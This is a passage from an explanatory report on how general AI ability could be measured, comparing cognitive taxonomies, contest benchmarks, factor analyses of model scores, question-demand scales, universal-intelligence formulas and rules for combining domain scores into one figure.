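| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills | Picking up a skill by watching somebody |
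| Memory | Keeping information over time | Remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Finding the likeliest explanation |
| Metacognition | Knowing and managing one's own thinking | Judging how likely an answer is to be right |
| Executive functions | Directing thought and action towards a goal | Suppressing a habitual response |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in a particular domain | Devising a scientific hypothesis |
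| Social cognition | Interpreting social situations and responding well | Negotiating |

The first eight are basic faculties. Problem solving and social cognition are composite, because they involve using several of the others together. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten would probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. They concede that researchers still have to demonstrate these links.

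The protocol has three stages. First, testers give the system a broad set of tasks for every faculty. The tasks should isolate particular abilities, stay private, and vary in format and in how hard people find them. An independent third party should check both the tasks and the results. Second, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions. Third, testers draw up a cognitive profile showing the percentage of those people the system outperformed on each faculty. They should also report how uncertain each result is, partly because a generative AI system can answer the same question differently each time.

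The paper illustrates the third stage with three hypothetical systems and does not score any real ones. Many of the necessary tests did not exist when it was published. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests available for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks for other faculties were public, so their contents could end up in a model's training data.

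### What the Kaggle contest produced

To fill the gaps, Burnell and colleagues launched a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The contest accepted entries from 17 March to 16 April 2026 and had five tracks, one for each of the four areas with large gaps and one for executive functions. The prizes totalled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every track and $25,000 for each of the four best entries overall.

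GAUGE, a metacognition benchmark, was one of the four overall winners, according to *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from Eros Innovation, which employs the GAUGE researchers. GAUGE measures how accurately a model judges its own confidence, whether it changes its behaviour when it is unsure, and whether the two are connected. For example, a model that gives its answer a 30% chance of being right should often decline to answer. The researchers tested eight models on mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. The press release gives no scores and mentions no human baseline, so it shows little about how well models do.

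zxsimon's *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes Turn Bench, a prize-winning entry on executive functions that consists of two sets of simple turn-based games. In the farm games, the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them automatically. The goal changes partway through, so a player may have to abandon a plan that was going well. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It kept building even after its output described this as a critical mistake.

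The battle games resemble a simplified Pokémon fight in which the player must discover which creatures beat which. Qwen3-30B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, found an ideal match-up on its third turn. It then tested the alternatives, confirmed they were worse, and committed to a plan only around turn 13, when the rules reversed. All five people who tried the games found them trivial.

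The games are useful because they isolate something recognisable as inflexible planning, whereas a failed office task could have many other causes. But five testers fall far short of the large, representative sample in the protocol. The public can also play the games online, so future models may encounter them in training. The blogger zxsimon points out that a score also depends partly on how well the prompt brings out what the model can do, and suggests testing each model with a range of prompts.

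### Where the two lists disagree

Some differences between the lists change what a system has to be able to do, while others are in how the abilities are grouped. Mathematics, for example, is its own domain in the CHC-based list, but Google DeepMind's taxonomy divides it between reasoning and problem solving. Working memory is also a full domain in the CHC-based list, but part of executive functions in DeepMind's taxonomy. These groupings affect the total, but a system would face similar tasks either way.

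The CHC-based list includes speed as an ability and gives it as much weight as reasoning. Burnell and colleagues would instead measure speed throughout, alongside the faculties, because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking. Their argument is strong for AI, because a developer could raise the speed score by moving the same model to faster chips, without making the system able to do anything new. Still, an ability can be useless if it is too slow, as when a self-driving car identifies a hazard too late.

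Only Google DeepMind's list includes metacognition, attention and social cognition as faculties, though the CHC-based list covers parts of them under other headings. Hendrycks and colleagues give 4 points for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements. A system that recognised the limits of its knowledge would presumably make fewer of them. They test theory of mind under reasoning and the recognition of facial expressions under vision. They have no heading for cooperation, negotiation or persuasion, so a system could score 100% without showing that it can negotiate.

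Lists of cognitive abilities differ in how they treat the body. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skill and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and moving parts. Yet one of their speed tasks is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. Burnell and colleagues list motor control under generation, next to operating a computer. If testers required motor control, a chatbot with no body would have a gap that better thinking could not close. Burnell and colleagues leave touch, smell and temperature out of their detailed taxonomy for now, because nobody knows how much these matter for intelligent behaviour.

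The CHC-based list is modeled on human abilities, but it gives 3 points for image generation. Burnell and colleagues cite native image generation as an example of something AI systems do and people don't, and their taxonomy has no entry for it. One sample task in the CHC-based list is to produce a short video of somebody typing on a keyboard. Most well-educated adults could film such a scene, but hardly any could generate one. A system without this ability could not score 100%, even though the definition of AGI does not obviously require it.

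### Is a human list the right one?

Psychologists dispute CHC theory. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, but they also cite published criticism, including a 2019 paper by Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom. Their team included Kevin McGrew, one of the theory's main developers, so their assessment of it is not independent.

Part of the difficulty is mathematical, since different maps can fit the same data. In the example with four tests, the statistician assumed two factors that correlate at 0.5. Suppose instead that every test depends on one general factor and on a factor specific to its pair, with every loading equal to √0.32, or about 0.57. The correlation is then 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64 within a pair and 0.32 across pairs, both the same as before. We cannot tell from the scores alone which account is right. Horn rejected a general factor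 and Carroll placed one at the top of his map, although the theory is named after both of them.

This dispute does little to weaken the AGI Score, which doesn't use a general factor. Disagreement over the number of broad abilities matters more, because each heading is worth 10 points. Hendrycks and colleagues also depart from the theory where they think they need to. They name a matching CHC ability for deduction and for induction, but none for theory of mind, planning or adaptation. The list is best understood as a practical checklist that draws heavily on CHC theory, and evidence for the theory supports only some of the checklist's entries.

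A deeper objection is that a list of human abilities may be the wrong one for machines. zxsimon finds it odd to describe language models as having cognitive abilities, since their internal workings don't resemble those of people. Burnell and colleagues accept that some human abilities may not matter for AI, and that AI systems may have others that people lack. They propose testing what a system accomplishes and ignoring how it does so. For example, a tester would check whether a system can reliably negotiate a contract, but not whether it does so as a person would.

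That answer works well when the tester directly observes what matters, but less well when a short task stands in for a larger ability, as it does in most tests on both lists. For people, decades of research connect test scores with performance elsewhere, and zxsimon points out that little such research exists for language models. Someone who makes few errors in a card-sorting test can probably cope when a colleague changes the plan, but a model that does equally well may have learned only to sort cards. Researchers would have to check, for each faculty, whether an AI's test scores predict its performance elsewhere.

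A list based on human abilities can also be too strict for some humans. In the CHC-based scheme, 16 points depend largely on sight: 10 for visual processing, 4 for visual working memory, and 2 for induction puzzles shown as pictures. A blind professor would lose most of them, yet nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues allow for this in principle, noting that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. By the same reasoning, a missing sense should probably count differently from a missing ability to reason or learn. The examples are also culturally biased, since Hendrycks and colleagues base them on English and draw many of them from American life.

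### Abilities or paid work

A tester could avoid psychology and list the work that people are paid to do, as OpenAI does in GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from real occupations. This approach fits the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. It also has the practical advantage that wages provide some outside evidence that a task matters, whereas the 10% weights in the AGI Score are one choice among many.

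However, a list of jobs measures economic value, which can come from narrow technology. The iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues separate human-level AI from what they call economy-level AI, and do not present their score as a direct predictor of automation. A system could do well on a list of jobs through specialised training in the most common kinds of office work and still be unable to learn a new board game.

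The two kinds of list also give different information when a system fails. If it produces incorrect accounts, an employer learns that it should not yet do the bookkeeping, but the cause could be poor arithmetic, a misread invoice or a forgotten instruction. Tests of separate abilities can help identify the cause, but they cannot show that a system with good arithmetic, reading and memory will combine them to produce correct accounts. Burnell and colleagues therefore treat the approaches as complementary, with cognitive tests to explain failures and tests on real work to guide deployment decisions and predict economic effects.

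A list of paid work is also less stable. If software makes a task so cheap that nobody pays a person to do it, the task may drop off the list, even though the ability behind it has not changed. A comparison of systems from different decades would then test them on different work. The list may also never include some valuable abilities that people use mostly outside their jobs, such as comforting a friend or finding their way around an unfamiliar town.

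## How should tasks be divided into categories?

Lists of abilities and lists of jobs both assume that a tester can say where one task ends and the next begins, but the boundaries are rarely clear from the tasks themselves. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) gives the example of finding a path through a maze. Mazes vary in width, height and wall layout, and a system may solve one and fail another, so a tester could count all mazes as one task, count small and large ones as two, or count every maze separately. Tasks can also be combined. Burden mentions solving an equation through poetry in Latin, which could count as mathematics, Latin, poetry or a new task. Because the number of tasks depends on how they are divided, a company's claim that its system can do a thousand different tasks shows very little about the system's breadth.

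A single question can also require several abilities. One item in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, describes a family of 180 children in which the ratio of boys to girls is 5 to 7 and the boys share $3,900. To find how much each boy receives, the system must read the problem, work out that there are 75 boys, and divide to get $52. Hendrycks and colleagues use GSM8K to test mathematics. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) treats it as a test of fluid reasoning. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) groups it with writing computer code, because both involve carrying out a procedure step by step. All three choices are reasonable, but they credit the same correct answer to different abilities.

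### The same answers under different headings

GPT-5's scores in the ten CHC-based domains show how much the choice of categories matters. The table shows how its overall score would change if a tester merged some of these domains, gave each merged domain the average of its parts, and weighted all the resulting domains equally. The first row comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, and the other two are illustrative arithmetic on their scores.

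| Grouping | Domains | GPT-5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 10 | 57% | 27% |
| Memory storage and retrieval merged | 9 | 61% | 28% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics merged | 8 | 47% | 19% |

The second row averages GPT-5's 0 for storage and 4 for retrieval into a 2, so its nine domains total 55 out of 90, or 61%. The third averages 9, 10 and 10 into a 9.7, so its eight domains total 37.7 out of 80, or 47%. The two totals differ by 14 percentage points, although GPT-5's answers are the same in both.

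The direction of the change is predictable. If n equally weighted domains have the average S, and a tester merges k of them whose own average is m, the new total is

(nS − (k − 1)m) / (n − k + 1).

This is higher than S whenever m is lower than S. A developer can therefore raise the total by merging the domains where its system is weak or splitting those where it is strong. As with Marten, requiring every domain to reach a minimum score does not avoid the problem, since merging the memory domains raises GPT-5's lowest score from 0 to 2.

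Both mergers are plausible. Earlier versions of CHC theory treated long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability. Ilić and Gignac found that knowledge and reading tests formed a single group in AI systems, which supports the other merger except for its inclusion of mathematics.

### Borrowing categories from psychology

The CHC-based list and Google DeepMind's faculties both start from research on people. One advantage is that psychologists drew up most of the categories long before anyone had an AI product to promote. But the number of categories isn't fixed. According to Ilić and Gignac, the latest version of CHC theory has about 16 broad abilities, of which perhaps seven are the most prominent. Hendrycks and colleagues use ten domains.

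Ilić and Gignac also checked whether categories of human ability fit AI systems. They used the results of 591 language models on 12 tests, assigning three tests to each of four CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, domain-specific knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. They then fitted a statistical model with these four abilities and a general factor above them. It failed because it gave negative values for two variances, and a variance cannot be negative.

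HellaSwag, one of the 12 tests, shows how hard it is to assign a test to an ability. The system reads a short scene, such as a woman trying to bath a reluctant dog, and picks the most plausible continuation. Ilić and Gignac classed this as fluid reasoning. Yet its scores correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two tests in that category, and at 0.95 with Winogrande, which they had classed as reading. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) had earlier classed HellaSwag as domain knowledge.

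*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* gives two conditions for a good category, both taken from psychology. Tests of the same ability should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly with one another than with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If scores on one mathematics test predict scores on another no better than they predict scores on a geography quiz, the results give no reason to treat mathematics as a separate ability. The HellaSwag benchmark clearly failed the second condition.

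This result shows that a category can be sound for people and still fail to group the results of AI systems, so a tester who borrows human categories has to check them against those results. It does not refute CHC theory. The 12 tests were existing AI benchmarks, not designed to separate the four abilities, so the labels may have been wrong rather than the theory.

### Deriving categories from AI results

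A tester could skip the borrowed labels and apply factor analysis directly to AI results, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of psychological tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) stresses that this analogy is mathematical, not cognitive, so a factor does not show why the scores are correlated.

The 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues was the first of this kind. It covered models from the GPT-3 generation, and Ilić and Gignac downloaded their data in March 2024, so both datasets are now mostly out of date. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had results on all five benchmarks in his main analysis.

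| Study | Models | Tests | What it found | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 | Three factors | 82% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading | 65.6% (general factor) |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One component | 90%, or 77% without the trend over time |

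The three factors in the 2023 study represented comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). The statistical fit was poor, as Burnell and colleagues expected with only 29 models, but they had some evidence for treating the factors as separate. Instruction-tuned models, which have extra training in following instructions, tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). If a change to a model can improve one ability and damage another, putting both in a single category would hide these effects.

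The later studies all found one dominant factor, and it explained more of the variation than the general factor in people, which typically explains 40 to 50%. There are several reasons not to conclude from this that language models have a single general ability or that the choice of categories hardly matters.

The percentages need some care. Krakauer uses principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted sum of test scores capturing as much of the variation as possible. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, the share that this sum captures is

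(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

Five unrelated tests would therefore still give 20%. Newer models tend to do better on everything, so Krakauer removed the part of each score that a model's release date predicts. The average correlation between the five benchmarks was then 0.71, and the formula gives (1 + 4 × 0.71) / 5, or about 77%, which matches his result. Part of the original 90% thus came from comparing old models with new ones.

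Size can produce a common factor in the same way. Among children aged four to fourteen, height and vocabulary correlate because both increase with age. Larger language models tend to do better on most tests, so scores on two tests can correlate even if the tests have no ability in common. In the 2023 study, the logarithm of model size correlated at 0.70 with the comprehension factor. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and a model's number of parameters. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that factors extracted from AI results often become stand-ins for size. In its alternative statistical model, size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, and the dominant factor disappears.

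Size is probably only part of the explanation. A correlation of 0.54 means that a straight-line relationship with size accounts for about 29% of the differences in the general factor. Training data could account for some of the rest. Developers train language models on overlapping collections of web text, in which history, arithmetic and code appear together. A model trained on more or better text may improve at all three, even if the three skills rely on different processes inside the network. Krakauer raises this possibility and adds that developers optimise their models for known benchmarks, a practice with no close equivalent in research on human intelligence.

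Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, the factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Four models are too few to establish a trend, as he acknowledges. The benchmarks were also becoming too easy. When every model scores near the maximum, the remaining differences are small and partly noise, which lowers the correlations between benchmarks even if no model has specialised.

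Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is what remains after removing the general component. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks become negative, with an average of −0.24, and he takes this as a sign of separate underlying abilities. But the calculation makes such a result almost inevitable. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the general component, so each model's five remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. Five quantities that always add up to zero and vary by similar amounts have an average correlation of −1/4. The pairs that stay positive are more interesting. MATH and GPQA Diamond, which test hard mathematics and science, still correlate at 0.59, though what remains after removing the general component is only a tenth of the variation.

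Factor analysis also misses weaknesses that all the models share, because it can only identify abilities on which test-takers differ, whether they are people or models. If every model in a study scored 0 for long-term memory storage, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, the analysis would produce no category for memory storage, and the list would omit the most serious gap.

### Rating what each question demands

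Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, object that extracted factors depend strongly on which models and benchmarks researchers use. They propose fixing a set of scales in advance and rating each test question's demands on every scale, so that a question that needs several abilities doesn't have to go under a single heading.

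Eleven of the 18 scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover branches of knowledge. Every scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this test may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

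The other two scales cover what makes a question harder or easier without changing the abilities it needs. Atypicality measures how unusual the question is, because a system may have seen a common one during training. Volume measures how much work a question involves. For example, a system that gets each simple addition right 95% of the time will get all ten right in a set of ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), although the arithmetic is no more advanced. Zhou and colleagues separately record how hard it is to guess the answer, since multiple choice makes guessing easier.

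Rating every question by hand would take too long, so a language model applies the written rules for each scale. *Scales++* (2025), which uses most of the same scales, names GPT-4o as the rater. Zhou and colleagues obtained 289,944 ratings for 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. A tester then gives the questions to an AI system, plots how its success changes as each demand rises, and turns each curve into an ability score. If a system scores (1, 2, 4, 2) on four abilities and a question's demands on them are (0, 4, 1, 0), the system will probably fail. The question demands 4 of the second ability, and the system has only 2.

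This makes results less sensitive to the mix of questions. Adding a thousand easy history questions to a test would raise most systems' percentage of correct answers, but it should not raise their estimated level of historical knowledge. The ratings also show what a benchmark measures. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks required abilities they were not meant to test, or covered too few levels of the ability they were meant to test.

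The results from 15 language models are also evidence against a single general ability. Knowledge scores depended mostly on model size, whereas scores for logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and understanding other minds improved in models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. A single factor would not separate these two kinds of progress.

People still have to choose the scales. The project's *ADELE technical blog* describes defining the abilities in advance, on the assumption that all cognitive tasks share some common ground. Zhou and colleagues consider working memory and processing speed not very informative for AI systems, while Hendrycks and colleagues give those two domains 20% of the AGI Score. Combining the 18 scales into a single total would also bring back the regrouping problem. With equal weights, the five knowledge scales would make up 28% of the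 total, compared with 10% for general knowledge in the AGI Score.

The ratings may also reflect what people find difficult, which could be a poor guide to what is difficult for a machine. Zhou and colleagues report that the language model's ratings agree well with those of human raters. This shows that the model follows the rating rules, but the rules may still not suit AI systems. Testing whether the ratings predict performance is a better check. Zhou and colleagues used them to predict which individual questions a system would get right, and their predictions were more accurate than those of the alternatives they tried, especially on tasks and benchmarks the predictor had not seen. This is good evidence that the scales capture something real about the 15 language models, although it does not show that these 18 scales are the only good set.

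### Weighting every possible environment

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to avoid categories altogether. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define an agent's intelligence as its average success across every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

The symbols have the following meanings:

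- π is the agent, meaning whatever chooses the actions.
- μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. It could be a maze, a card game or a simulated office.
- E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward lies between 0 and 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on a chosen reference machine.
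- Υ(π) is the resulting intelligence score.

An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long gets a weight of 2^(−10), or about one in a thousand. One that needs 20 bits gets about one in a million. Each environment enters the sum separately with its own weight, so nobody has to decide whether chess and draughts belong in the same category. The definition also doesn't list human abilities, so it could apply to a person, an animal or a machine.

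Nobody can calculate this score exactly. Finding K(μ) requires checking every shorter program to confirm that none of them simulates the same environment. Some run for a very long time, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. A researcher can find a short program for an environment but cannot, in general, prove that it is the shortest. The sum also covers infinitely many environments. Researchers can approximate the score by testing an agent on a sample of randomly generated programs, but the sample depends on the programming language they choose.

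The definition has the same dependence through its reference machine. If the machine's programming language has a built-in command for simulating chess, the chess program takes only a few bits and chess carries a large weight. Without that command, the program has to specify the board and the rules, so chess counts for almost nothing. For any two machines, the length of the shortest program for an environment differs by at most c bits, where c is the same for every environment. But the weights can still differ by a factor of 2^c, which is about 10³⁰ if c is only 100.

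Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that, for any computable agent, one reference machine puts it arbitrarily close to the top of the scale and another puts it arbitrarily close to the bottom. Restricting the choice to machines that seem natural and have no special commands is difficult because "natural" has no generally accepted definition. Using a reference machine therefore replaces the choice of categories with the choice of a machine, which is harder for an outsider to inspect.

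The formula also gives negligible weight to many tasks that people care about, such as negotiating a contract or looking after a patient, because they take place in environments that would need extremely long programs. A system could fail at every example an employer might name and lose almost no score for any of them. This is defensible in a theory of intelligence for any possible agent, but it makes the formula a poor test of whether a system covers the range of human work or thought.

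### Can any benchmark stand for everything?

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no finite benchmark can measure general ability. The title refers to a children's book in which Sesame Street's Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. Some of its rooms are strangely specific, such as the Carrot Room, and others are vague. A final door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

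Raji and colleagues see the same problem in influential benchmarks such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks. Particular people assembled each benchmark at a particular time, often from whatever data and tasks were available, so its contents are limited and reflect their choices. A high score shows only that a system can do what is in the benchmark, even if the benchmark is called "general". Adding more tasks does not remove this limit. Raji and colleagues would rather use benchmarks for specific, clearly described purposes.

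A benchmark can't sample tasks the way an opinion poll samples voters, although one reply compares the two. A poll can describe millions of voters after questioning a thousand because pollsters know roughly who the voters are and can select them at random. Nobody has a list of all tasks to sample from, and nobody could complete one, because tasks can combine in endless ways.

The best reply is to use the benchmark to measure abilities that help predict performance elsewhere, rather than trying to represent every task in it. Burden illustrates this with mazes. If a system solves 80% of the mazes in a test, that figure describes only those mazes, and the tester could raise it by adding easier ones. Reporting the largest maze the system can reliably solve is more useful because the result applies to mazes outside the set, and anyone can check it by building a new one. The demand scales of Zhou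 and colleagues apply the same idea to language models, and their success in predicting results on new benchmarks shows that a finite test can support claims about tasks it doesn't include.

This reply has limits because the test's 16,108 questions can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of demands. With 18 scales and six levels on each, from 0 to 5, there are 6¹⁸ combinations, or about 100 trillion. Predictions for untested combinations assume that a system behaves regularly between the tested ones. Burden gives a hypothetical counterexample, a chess program that beats the world champion and loses to an amateur. The scales also cannot predict failures caused by demands they don't measure, such as recognising a voice. Raji and colleagues are therefore right that a benchmark cannot show that a system can do everything, but it can support a narrower claim, such as that a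 system usually succeeds on text questions rated up to level 3 on each of the 18 scales. New questions can prove that claim wrong.

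## How should scores be combined, and which humans set the bar?

Hendrycks and colleagues calculate a system's AGI Score as the plain average of its scores in ten CHC-based domains. A system with full marks in nine domains but no long-term memory storage would therefore score 90%. They acknowledge this as a limitation of their scheme, describing the result as a form of amnesia and warning that the total could mislead people. Combining the scores into a single number requires deciding how far strength in one domain should make up for weakness in another.

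### From the average to the weakest score

Suppose a system has n scores, s₁ to sₙ, each between 0 and 1. The arithmetic mean is

(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.

A gain of 0.1 adds the same amount wherever it occurs. The minimum, min(s₁, …, sₙ), depends only on the lowest score. The power mean covers the ground between them:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1, the power mean is the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. With p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p approaches minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. If p is 0 or less, a single score of 0 makes the result 0.

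GPT-5's ten scores are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. The table shows five ways of combining scores, applied to GPT-5, to a system with nine perfect scores and one zero, and to a version of GPT-5 that scores 0.3 on memory storage. The combined figures are illustrative arithmetic, not published results.

| Rule | GPT-5 | Nine perfect scores and a zero | GPT-5 with 0.3 for storage |
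|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Power mean (p = 0.5) | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

Each of these rules has a drawback. An exponent of 0.5 still gives the system with amnesia a score of 0.81. The geometric mean is too sensitive near zero. GPT-5's overall score would jump from 0 to 0.39 if its storage score rose to just 0.01, which is hardly different from having no storage. The minimum doesn't reflect progress in the other nine domains, and one unlucky result in any domain can lower the whole score.

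### Averaging over the exponents

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing a single exponent by averaging the power mean over all of them from −1 to 1:

½ ∫ Mₚ dp, from p = −1 to p = 1.

The argument for penalising imbalance is that cognitive abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs lasting storage. Similarly, the weakest component of a complex machine can limit the whole. Fourati also cites evidence that people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others. This is weaker support because it shows that abilities are correlated in people, not that one depends on another. Research linking children's reasoning to their working memory and processing speed supports the argument more directly.

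Fourati's measure gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%, compared with averages of 27% and 58%. (Hendrycks and colleagues now give GPT-5 a total of 57%.) GPT-5 therefore looks much further from the goal on Fourati's measure, although its score is more than three times GPT-4's, rather than about twice.

The 24% depends on two choices, one of which is the range of exponents. With GPT-5's current scores and a true zero for storage, the measure is about 22% when averaged over exponents from −1 to 1, but it would be about 43% from 0 to 1. A system with a zero on any ability gets 0 at every exponent at or below 0, so half of Fourati's range adds nothing to GPT-5's result. For the same reason, the system with nine perfect scores would get only about 36%.

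The other choice is the floor, the small positive number that replaces a score of zero. Fourati uses one millionth, so that a single zero does not make the whole geometric mean zero. This is why Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 when the true figure is 0. A floor of one thousandth would roughly double the result, to about 31%, yet scores given in whole points out of ten are too coarse to distinguish a thousandth from a millionth. The floor accounts for only a point or two of the overall measure.

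As outside support for the 24% figure, Fourati notes that it is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles, where the Pro version solved about 18% and another version about 10%. This is not persuasive, because the share of puzzles solved and the share of human ability are different quantities, and another benchmark would have given a different result. For example, Fourati's appendix lists a score of 88% for the closely related GPT-5.1 on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond.

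That appendix applies the measure to four models from 2025 on 17 benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first, with 67%. The ranking can depend on the rule. GPT-5.1 has a higher average than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 58 against 57, but a lower harmonic mean, 11 against 17. Much of the gap in harmonic mean comes from MathArena Apex, a set of very hard contest problems on which GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% and Claude 1.6%. Another 0.6 points there, which few people would call a sign of greater generality, would have raised GPT-5.1's harmonic mean from about 11 to 14.

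### Separating generality from capability

A score of 1% on a contest that nearly everyone fails shows a different kind of weakness from a score of 1% on remembering an address. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) take difficulty into account in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. They call a system fully general if it succeeds at every task up to some level of difficulty, however low.

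In their example, two agents have the same average score, 0.625, over six tasks, but the first is less general. This is hard to see from the task scores, because the first agent gets some items right in every task while the second fails two tasks completely. Sorting the items by difficulty and subject shows that the second agent fails mainly because the items are hard, whereas the first fails everything in one subject, including the easy items.

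To measure this, a tester plots the share of items a system gets right, ψ(h), against their difficulty h. Capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh.

Spread measures how far the curve departs from a clean step, with success on everything up to a point and failure on everything beyond it:

S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²).

Generality is 1/S. The three invented systems below have the same capability on tasks whose difficulty runs from 0 to 10.

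| Pattern of success | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 5, nothing above | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Half of the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Nothing up to difficulty 5, everything above | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

A system with no memory storage would resemble the middle row, because it would fail the easy memory tasks along with the hard ones. An average over domains might give it the same score as a system that has trouble only with the hardest tasks in each domain.

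Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that high capability does not guarantee high generality. They compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on letter series, in which the solver has to continue a sequence of letters. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet were very capable, but less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that followed such steps but failed simple ones that followed another pattern. Among 496 people who solved mazes, the correlation between capability and generality was only 0.03, so the better solvers were neither more nor less consistent in their success.

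This measure of generality can't stand alone as a test of general intelligence, since a system that does every trivial task and nothing else has infinite generality. On another benchmark, simple learning programs were more general than people of similar capability. A claim about AGI would need to report both generality and capability. It would also need an agreed scale of difficulty, because the choice of scale can change which system ranks as most general. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species, the most general was a type of decision tree on one scale and a support vector machine, a different kind of classifier, on the other.

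### Unequal weights

A plain average also gives every domain the same weight. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, and accept that others would be reasonable. If the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1, the total is

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

Doubling the weight of memory storage relative to the other domains would lower GPT-5's total from 57% to 52%, and dropping the speed domain would raise it to 60%. A tester who could choose any weights could give GPT-5 any score from 0% to 100%.

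LAPITHS, a framework that Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, developed to judge whether AI systems are plausible models of human cognition, shows how much one weight can decide. Its generality score covers four cognitive domains (quantitative knowledge, reasoning, vision and language) and one sensorimotor domain. A system gets 0, 0.5 or 1 in each, and the formula is

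G = 0.5 × (average of the four cognitive domains) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor score).

A chatbot that covered all four cognitive domains but had no sensorimotor ability would score 0.5, the maximum possible without that ability. With equal weights for the five domains, it would score 0.8. A robot with full sensorimotor ability but no ability to reason, calculate, see or use language would also score 0.5, so two systems with no abilities in common can get the same total.

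Da Pelo and colleagues justify the weight by the importance of the body in human cognition. The weight suits their aim of comparing AI with people better than it would suit a test of AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, where motor skill counts for almost nothing. LAPITHS also leaves memory and speed out of the generality score and considers them instead when judging how well a system's performance matches that of people, so the system with amnesia could get full marks for generality.

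### When a strength can make up for a weakness

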